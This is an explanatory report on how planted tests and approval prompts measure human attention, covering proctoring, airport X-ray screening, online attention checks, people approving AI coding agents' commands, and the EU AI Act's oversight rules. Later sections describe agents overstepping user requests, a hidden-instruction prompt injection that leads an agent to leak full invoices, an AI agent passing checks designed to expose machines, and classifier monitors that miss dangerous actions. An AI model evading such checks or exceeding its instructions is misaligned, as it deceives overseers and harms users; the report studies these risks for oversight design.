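Unlike a driver who has adapted to a pedal or a steering reminder, an honest exam candidate who holds still gains only a lower risk of a false accusation, and has less attention left for the questions. Tracy said half her brain was concentrating on not making a wrong move.

Some honest students have to change their behavior more than others. In the survey by Pokorny and colleagues, 22 students mentioned a disability or a medical or mental health condition without being asked, and 15 of them said proctoring harmed their mental health. One student with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) looks around in order to think, and always worries about being flagged for it. Another described the strain of "being forced to focus on looking like you aren't cheating, when you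 aren't".

Skin colour may matter too. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a study of 357 students in which proctoring software flagged those with darker skin significantly more often. Woldeab and Brothen found only a slight difference between white and non-white students' Proctorio scores, which could have been due to chance. Some students with dark skin told The Washington Post that they shone bright lights at their faces because they feared the software would not recognise them.

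Universities could reduce these problems by telling students exactly which movements are harmless, but the same information might reassure people who plan to cheat. General explanations seem to help only a little. Among students whose lecturers had explained the software, 28% told Pokorny and colleagues that the explanation made them feel better about it, 6% felt worse and 66% felt no different. Giving the movement and sound flags less weight might help more, since at Twente they marked honest students and did not expose the cheaters.

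## Airport screeners and online workers tested with planted items

The proctoring software at Twente scored students' movements, not their answers. A planted test checks whether the operator gets a known item right, so a practised movement like a train driver's pedal rhythm isn't enough to pass. But operators may still learn to recognise the tests, or become good at finding only the kinds of item the tests contain. Research on airport X-ray screening and paid online surveys gives some idea of how often this happens.

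### Threats that exist only on the screen

Most airports that test screeners with planted items use threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software stores images of guns, knives and bombs, and occasionally merges one with the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It matches the colour and brightness so that the weapon appears to be inside the bag. In one study of 333 screeners, the software did this to one bag in 50.

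If the screener raises the alarm over a projected threat, a message says that the threat was a projection. If the screener doesn't respond in time, a message says that they missed one. A different message appears when they raise the alarm over a bag with no projected threat. No message appears when they clear an ordinary bag.

The software also records each screener's catch rate. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they can go back to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners therefore have a strong reason to catch the projections, even if they never see a real bomb.

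### Why people miss rare targets

A screener may go a whole career without seeing a real threat, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

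People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The game data alone can't rule out that some of the rarest items were also harder to see.

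People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer, or because they want more evidence before they say yes. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Let *H* be the share of targets that someone reports, *F* the share of empty pictures in which they wrongly report one, and *z* the function that converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Then:

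- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Someone who reports 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of empty pictures has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. If the criterion rises to 0.8 and sensitivity stays the same, that person reports only 68% of targets and raises false alarms on about 2% of empty pictures. They can see as well as before but now say "nothing there" in doubtful cases.

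*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true average is probably lower.

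Habit may also contribute. Someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again before they have finished deciding, much like the automatic responses of train drivers. In one experiment, people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that habit explains the effect in some circumstances, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, listed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and forcing people to answer more slowly did not help. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, led people to find more of the rare ones, though the bursts also produced more false alarms.

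### Planted targets change what people look for

Planted tests might help in the same way, because they make targets seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 25 of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. For half the students, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by a message showing where it was. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. These students caught more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

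The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. This may be because the planted targets influenced where students looked first. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and students' first dozen or so glances at a display went more often to shapes that resembled it.

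A fourth experiment removed the messages for some students, so that planted displays looked exactly like the others. Students still improved on the commonly planted letter, so they were not just picking out the tests. Across all students in the experiment, the share of commonly planted letters they caught rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The share for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be chance.

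This looks like adaptation without intent. Nobody told the students to favour one letter, yet within a session their eyes went to the one planted in the tests. Some may have done this on purpose, since the researchers don't report asking whether students had noticed the imbalance. Either way, a supervisor who judged the students by the planted letter would have overestimated how well they found the other. An airport could make the same mistake if its library lacked a new type of weapon.

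It's hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over to an airport. The students were looking for simple letters, and a quarter of their displays contained one. One projection per 50 bags puts a target in only 2% of them, close to the rate at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. Becker and colleagues point out that varied images of weapons might lead screeners to look for weapons in general, which an experiment with letters can't test. They also cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that hadn't, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

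Feedback could help or hurt performance. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "absent" was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every picture. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback is confirmation that no target was present. Threat image projection omits these confirmations, so it probably avoids most of the problem.

Adding a second screener is another way to catch more targets. In breast screening, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A second screener costs more but doesn't require anyone to guess what the target will look like.

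### Signs that a threat is fake

A planted test measures attention to real threats only if screeners can't tell it is a test. An ethnographer who studied airport work reported in 2017 that screeners recognised some projections because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues set out to measure how often projections looked artificial.

Five of the nine screeners interviewed at the start had seen threats in impossible positions or at odd angles, such as an object that seemed to pass through another. Four said some images had no flaws but showed something no attacker would do, like leaving a gun on top of a small purse. None had noticed any clue outside the picture, such as a delay or a noise from the computer.

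Another 51 screeners then rated 600 projections from the airport where they worked.

| Rating | All projections | In a bag | On loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely position | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Artificial angle | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| At least one of these | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Loose items cause most of the problems because the software has few places to put a gun where someone might really have hidden it. In a cluttered bag, objects overlap anyway, and it is hard to tell from an X-ray which is on top. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore recommend projecting more threats into bags, but keeping some on trays so that screeners don't stop looking there.

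Busy screeners might recognise fewer than 34% of the tests at work. The raters had an hour's introduction to the possible flaws, as much time as they wanted, and a button that outlined the threat. Before they considered specific flaws, they rated only 14% of the images as artificial in general. A gun on a purse may also be easy to catch because it is in plain view, even if the screener doesn't think of it as a test.

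### Learning the library

Screeners could also learn to recognise the planted images. In a laboratory experiment, people practised finding knives in X-ray pictures of bags over five sessions. They became faster and more accurate, but eye tracking showed that they had become better at recognising the knives, not at searching the bags. Their performance fell when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives.

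Much of this learning is useful. A screener who has seen a pistol from twenty angles will probably be better at spotting a real one. The learning becomes a problem when people treat the catch rate for familiar images as the catch rate for everything else.

Screeners would take a while to memorise a whole image library on the job. At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the software showed each threat image in their sample about 376 times in a year, on average. If 200 screeners shared those projections, each would have seen a given image about twice. Screeners should learn to recognise the signs of a projection more quickly, because the same signs appear with many different weapons.

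An airport could test whether screeners are remembering its planted threat images by replacing them with new ones. If catch rates dropped and then recovered, screeners had probably been remembering the old images. If catch rates stayed high, screeners might be recognising flaws in how the software merges the threat and bag pictures, or they might be good at finding weapons. To find out which, the airport could use pictures that combine a threat and a bag in advance, which staff can check for flaws. This works only where screeners can't see the actual luggage, because the bag on the screen is a different one.

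### What a high catch rate can hide

Suppose a reviewer recognises a share *r* of the tests as tests and catches all of those, and catches a share *p* of everything else, including real threats. Then:

- measured catch rate = *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*

If a reviewer recognises half of the tests and catches 14% of both the remaining tests and real threats, the measured rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57. A supervisor might conclude from this that the reviewer catches more than half of real threats, when the true figure is 14%.

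The measured rate can also rise while performance falls. A new screener who recognises none of the tests might catch 50% of them and 50% of real threats. A year later, the same screener might recognise and catch half of the tests, but be so inattentive that they catch only 14% of everything else. Their measured rate would have risen from 50% to 57%, while the share of real threats they miss would have risen from 50% to 86%.

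Rearranging the formula gives the true rate, *p* = (measured rate − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*), for any assumed recognition rate *r*. At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the measured rate averaged 88%.

| Share of tests recognised | Catch rate for everything else |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 14% (those rated artificial in general) | 86% |
| 34% (those with any flaw or unrealistic scenario) | 82% |
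| 50% | 76% |
| 80% | 40% |

So even if screeners had been able to tell that every image the raters faulted was a test, they would still have caught about 82% of the rest. The visible flaws at that airport probably raised the measured detection rate only a little. For the true rate to be as low as 14%, screeners would have had to recognise about 86% of the test images as tests.

The formula also assumes that an unrecognised test is as hard to catch as a real threat, but the software doesn't try to hide weapons as a real attacker would. Riz à Porta and colleagues think projection overstates detection for this reason as well. They consider it more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projections also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

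Tests with real objects avoid the problem of artificial images. In covert tests in the United States, government testers carried banned items through checkpoints, and Claims Journal (2016) reports that screeners missed 67 of 70. That is a catch rate of 4%, compared with 88% for projections. The gap can't all be put down to recognition, because the figures come from different countries and covert testers can hide items on their bodies, where the baggage X-ray would not show them. The testers may also have known a checkpoint's weak points better than most attackers would.

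Comparing both kinds of test at the same airports would be more informative, but American records were too poor for this. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, found that in each year from 2009 to 2014 some airports had not submitted their projection results, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration, which employs the screeners, had not checked the results it did have for national trends. It had also concluded that earlier results from one of its two covert programmes were unreliable and probably too high. The GAO left the scores out of its public report, so outsiders can't check whether catch rates rose as screeners gained experience with the projections, or whether covert tests showed the same trend.

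### Could screeners recognise tests without noticing?

Screeners told interviewers about flaws they had seen in the projected images, so they knew they were recognizing at least some of them. They might also respond to flaws they can't describe. A slight difference in an edge's sharpness could draw a screener's eye to a projected gun, and the screener would believe they had simply spotted a gun.

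There is no evidence that screeners learn to recognize planted images by flaws they don't consciously notice. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise the possibility, but they asked screeners to rate flaws, and ratings can reveal only the flaws that people notice. Visual search experiments with repeated displays make it plausible, but researchers still dispute whether participants were unaware of what they had learned, and airport images are far more varied than those displays.

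To test whether screeners unknowingly recognize projected images, researchers could project harmless objects. They would use the usual software to add an umbrella to the X-rays of some bags, and compare these with X-rays of bags that contained a real umbrella. If experienced screeners looked sooner at the projected umbrellas, or raised more alarms over them, they would be reacting to the projection. Testing new screeners too would show whether the reaction grows with exposure. Afterwards, the researchers could show everyone pairs of pictures and ask which umbrella was projected. If screeners had reacted to the projections but could only guess in this test, that would be good evidence that they recognized the projections without realizing it.

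Until someone does this, a high catch rate on planted items is hard to interpret for any operator, including people who review AI output.

### Attention checks for online workers

Planted tests are also common in paid online work. On marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people fill in surveys and label pictures or text for small payments. A survey may include an attention check, such as a sentence in the instructions asking people to ignore the next question and type a certain phrase. In labelling work, an employer can mix in items whose correct labels it already knows, and turn away workers who get too many wrong. AI developers train their systems on labels from such workers, so careless answers can affect how a model behaves.

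In three experiments published in 2016, online workers passed attention checks far more often than American university students who took the same surveys online for course credit. Researchers had long worried that these workers paid little attention.

| Attention check | Workers who passed | Students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known check, with the instruction inside a long block of text | 95% | 39% |
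| A new check in the same format | 96% | 26% |
| A new format, with the instruction at the end of a three-sentence introduction | 26% | 2% |

The researchers had just written the second and third checks, so workers can't have remembered the answers. But they could have recognised the second as a check, since it had the same long paragraph and box to type in. The third lacked those clues, and three-quarters of the workers failed it. A worker who passes a familiar kind of check may still skip instructions elsewhere.

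The third check may just have been harder. Students did much worse on it too. It asked people to tick two minor political parties that most of them presumably didn't support, so some may have read the instruction and ignored it. Workers still did much better than students, which is hard to explain by familiarity with the format.

The best evidence that workers were really reading came from a question that didn't look like a check. Participants imagined being on a beach and said how much they would pay for a can of soda. For some, the soda came from a fancy resort, and for others, from a run-down grocery shop. Only someone who noticed this detail would name a higher price for the resort. The soda's source clearly affected workers' prices but only slightly affected students', and this difference between the groups was larger than chance would usually produce (*p* = 0.04).

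So the workers probably were more attentive, at least to wording, but practice may not be the reason. The researchers admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and had 95% of their work approved. Because some employers reject work that fails a check, careless workers may have dropped below the approval threshold and been excluded. Earlier research had found that workers with more completed tasks and better approval records passed more checks, but that could also reflect who stays in the job. Researchers would have to follow the same people from their first tasks to see whether they change.

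Checks that increase workers' attention may also change how they read. The psychologists suggested that workers who expect trick questions may treat every question with suspicion and read more into its wording than its author meant. Their answers would then be careful but unlike an ordinary reader's. This is a form of reactivity, and an employer who wanted a typical person's first impression, perhaps to label training data, would not get it.

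### Answers that no person wrote

AI systems can now pass these checks too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that answered surveys as a person would. Across 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of the checks, which included logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines.

If AI systems pass a check more often than people do, using the check slightly raises the share of survey answers written by AI. Suppose an AI system writes 5% of the answers and people pass the check 95% of the time, as the workers in the first experiment did. After the researcher discards the answers of those who failed, the AI system's share rises to 5.2%, because nearly all the discarded answers came from people.

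Westwood's experiment shows what an AI system can do but doesn't measure how many survey answers come from one. In a reply, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and later papers overstate the danger and conflate different risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and one of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on an analysis that found chatbots were not yet infiltrating the data. The analysis also had authors from Prolific, though Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who studies fraudulent survey data, called it rigorous.

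People still account for much of the bad data in online surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by the psychologist Litman, who found groups on social networks that trade advice on getting into paid surveys. Some of what looked like bot activity came from people in other countries who spoke little English.

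Someone who hands a whole survey to an AI system does so knowingly, which makes it circumvention. Adaptation without intent is easier to imagine when the change is gradual. A worker might let an AI system suggest labels, check each one at first, and check fewer as the suggestions keep getting the known-answer items right. Those items would still show that the labels were accurate on the planted questions, but no longer that a person had looked at them.

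## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Coding agents write software by editing files and running commands on a person's computer, and many of them pause for that person's approval first. A programmer who approves a command without checking it may lose files or publish a password, whereas an online worker who accepts an AI system's labels without checking them may spoil some data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used coding agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

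### What a permission prompt asks for

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can read and search files freely. In its manual mode, it shows the user each proposed action before it runs a command or changes a file. It then waits until the user allows the action once, tells it to stop prompting for that kind of command, or refuses.

Reviewing a command properly takes some work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to ask exactly which files and accounts the command touches, whether its effects are reversible and whether it could reveal a password. Like a driver's nudge of the steering wheel, an approval click is only a proxy for attention, because it doesn't show whether the user has asked any of these questions.

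Clicking "approve" also brings quick relief, like silencing the horn in a train cab, because it ends the interruption and lets the work resume. A programmer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast tool. The person who approves usually also wants the finished work, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the output.

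Even a conscientious user may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Of the 290 user reports in that study, 31 involved prompts that contained too little information, and 80 involved actions that users had let the agent take without asking.

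### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. Anthropic concluded that many people were approving individual commands by reflex.

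That may be true, but a high approval rate is poor evidence for it, because most commands are harmless. Let *d* be the share of prompts that deserve a refusal, *h* the share of those that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses anyway. Then:

- approval rate = 1 − *dh* − (1 − *d*)*f*

Suppose one prompt in 100 asks for approval of a dangerous command, and nobody refuses a harmless one. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts, while a reviewer who misses six of every seven dangerous commands approves 99.9%. Their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though the second reviewer protects the computer much less well.

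The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. It means that refusals fell by more than half, but users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad proposals, or different people may have been using it. Anthropic's accounts don't show how much each of these contributed.

The comparison with plans is somewhat more informative because it shows that people don't accept everything the agent proposes. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with. They may reject it because they prefer another approach, without having spotted any danger.

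### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous commands, but described the work to them as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

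The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a separate AI model) decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's counts of the disagreements make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
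| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If both had checked every command and either could have stopped it, together they would have caught 89.6% of the commands they were meant to catch, barely more than the classifier alone.

With this many testers, chance could have shifted the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way in their own work. The testers had no files to lose, and 82% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People reviewing commands on their own computers might therefore catch more than 13.6%.

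Higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. These are self-reports, and people who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. But the difference between the two groups persisted after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

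Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify changing its default setting, so an independent replication would be valuable. The experiment also measured only missed dangers, so a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100% while making the agent useless. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, which partly addresses this concern.

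### Why catches fell as sessions went on

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same.

Most of the failure was there from the start. Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on and 95% later, so they would still have approved most of them even if Anthropic had kept everyone as careful as they were at first. Some testers may have formed the habit of approving prompts before the study began.

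Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. If the vendor did not choose the command's position at random, people who reached 50 prompts might have differed from the rest, for example by clicking through prompts faster.

If the decline is real, the testers may have been tired. They may have habituated to the prompts and stopped noticing them, or started clicking automatically. Or they may have learned that the prompts were harmless, a reasonable conclusion after 50 of them. Researchers could test these explanations by changing what happens after the fiftieth prompt. As with the new tones in the locomotive simulator, an unfamiliar design should help people who have habituated but not those who are tired. If testers had learned to expect harmless commands, showing them that they had just approved a dangerous one should make them more careful.

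Dangerous commands may also be easy to miss because they are rare, like weapons in airport X-rays. In two smaller studies of agents, where bad requests were common, people caught a much larger share of them.

| Study and type of prompt | Bad requests per session | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompts | 1, among dozens in longer sessions | 13.6% |
| Yan, a plain-language prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
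| Hossain and colleagues, a short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, a summary linked to earlier steps | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The first of these smaller studies, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some were fairly innocent, and nearly everyone allowed one of them, a phone call to the airport. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked the other six 68% of the time. They were also reading plain English for a few minutes, so rarity can't explain all of the gap between their results and Anthropic's.

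Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's study. Another group answered only ten prompts, including all seven for the unrequested actions, and blocked 54% of those actions. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, mostly telling the agent to ask them, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. All three groups said they felt highly in control. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, so the study is weak evidence about someone who faces hundreds a day.

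### When the danger isn't in the prompt

A reviewer can read every word of an approval prompt and still approve something harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

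The researchers split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group different information. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those who also saw its exact details approved 43%, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well approved 33%. The last group saw the same facts organised into a statement of what the action would do, and approved 24%, although the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

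Better information therefore seems to help, but people take longer to decide. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 33 seconds with the organised version and 39 seconds with the full log. Someone answering 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes with the short description and more than an hour with the full log. People also became slightly more likely to refuse safe requests as they saw more information.

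### Checks that miss the fault

Developers also review the code an agent has written, and they can miss faults even when they put in some effort. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. People fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 such tasks. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed it.

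Participants did some checking of the code beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they often reran an example that could not reveal the fault or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

The second half of the study shows that practice can improve review. After three tasks, the researchers showed people how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They chose more useful checks and interpreted them better, though they did not check more often. Permission prompts seldom provide this kind of feedback, because a user who approves a bad command may not learn of the damage until much later, if at all.

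A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast the effect fades.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve commands without much scrutiny. Of the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Code stays available for inspection, whereas an approval prompt interrupts other work, and the developer has to predict what the command will do.

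### What changes with experience

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the developers who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approved by default. These self-reports probably understate the decline. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

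Experienced users turn off approval prompts more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published in February. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

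People may learn to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. Interviews with 17 experienced developers in Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) support this. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

People who interrupt an agent more often aren't necessarily supervising it better. Someone who has turned off approval prompts can't use them to refuse an action, so interrupting becomes the main way to stop the agent. But an interruption comes too late to stop a command that deletes files in an instant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that part of the shift towards automatic approval may come from default settings. At the time, Claude Code asked about every action by default, so users who wanted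 it to act more independently had to change the setting themselves.

By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. These users had deliberately chosen to stop the agent from asking, rather than drifting into approving without review.

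### Handing approval to a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent can still read files and edit those in its project without a check, since users can review and undo the edits. A classifier checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The first check is quick and errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a second, more careful check.

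Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a bad excuse can't affect its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A classifier also makes mistakes, though it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged then that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

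Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

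The programmer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but he pointed out in a blog post that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through (Willison, 2026). He also wanted more independent evidence that it could resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison still preferred to run agents where they can't reach anything valuable, a precaution that works even if both the person and the classifier miss an attack.

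### Reviewers whom nobody checks

There is good evidence that people approve AI agents' actions without adequate review. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was a planted test, so the result doesn't depend on testers' reports of their own attention. Some testers may have read the command and misjudged it, but it seems unlikely that most did.

The evidence that this grows with exposure is weaker. People caught less as a session went on, and many developers say they have become less careful, but nobody has measured the same people's catch rates over weeks or months.

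Some people are more aware than others that they are not checking an AI's output. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One knew he was not checking and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when she was busy, she "might not even realize" it. Several noticed only when something went wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that did not exist.

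Approving without review differs from a train driver's habit of pressing the pedal, because a permission prompt is a check on the agent, not the person. Claude Code doesn't test whether the user has read the command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions, so most users probably face no later check either. They have learned what to expect from the prompts and how to get back to work, but they have no monitor to adapt to.

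That changes if an employer or regulator starts treating approvals as proof of human oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long approvers take and how often they refuse, and testing them with planted errors. Some measures would be poor proxies for review. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed hidden faults spent a larger share of their time not typing, so software that rewarded constant activity would have favoured those who missed them. The people who fixed the faults also took nearly twice as long over the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. But if an employer set a minimum review time, reviewers might learn to leave the prompt open longer before they clicked.

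## Rules and designs for human oversight of AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Writing ordinary software with a coding agent is not classed as high-risk, so the rule doesn't cover most of the permission prompts that programmers answer. But the officials who enforce it will need a way to tell a person who reviews an AI system's work from one who only approves it, which those prompts don't provide.

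### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable those people to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
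- stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 only requires a provider to make these things possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", and sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on enforcing the rule through contracts, reads the article as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. On this reading, a stop button that doesn't work fails the requirement, but a reviewer with a working button can meet it without ever looking closely enough to see a reason to press it.

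Automation bias is the Act's term for relying too much on a system's output. Knowing about it may not help much. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew that he wasn't checking the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also see a mismatch, because the provider must make awareness possible but the bias develops in the deployer's workplace. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning appeared on a screen, but not that anyone kept it in mind.

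According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

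### When it applies and what counts as proof

Article 14 does not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. The regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
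| Systems covered by product-safety law, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

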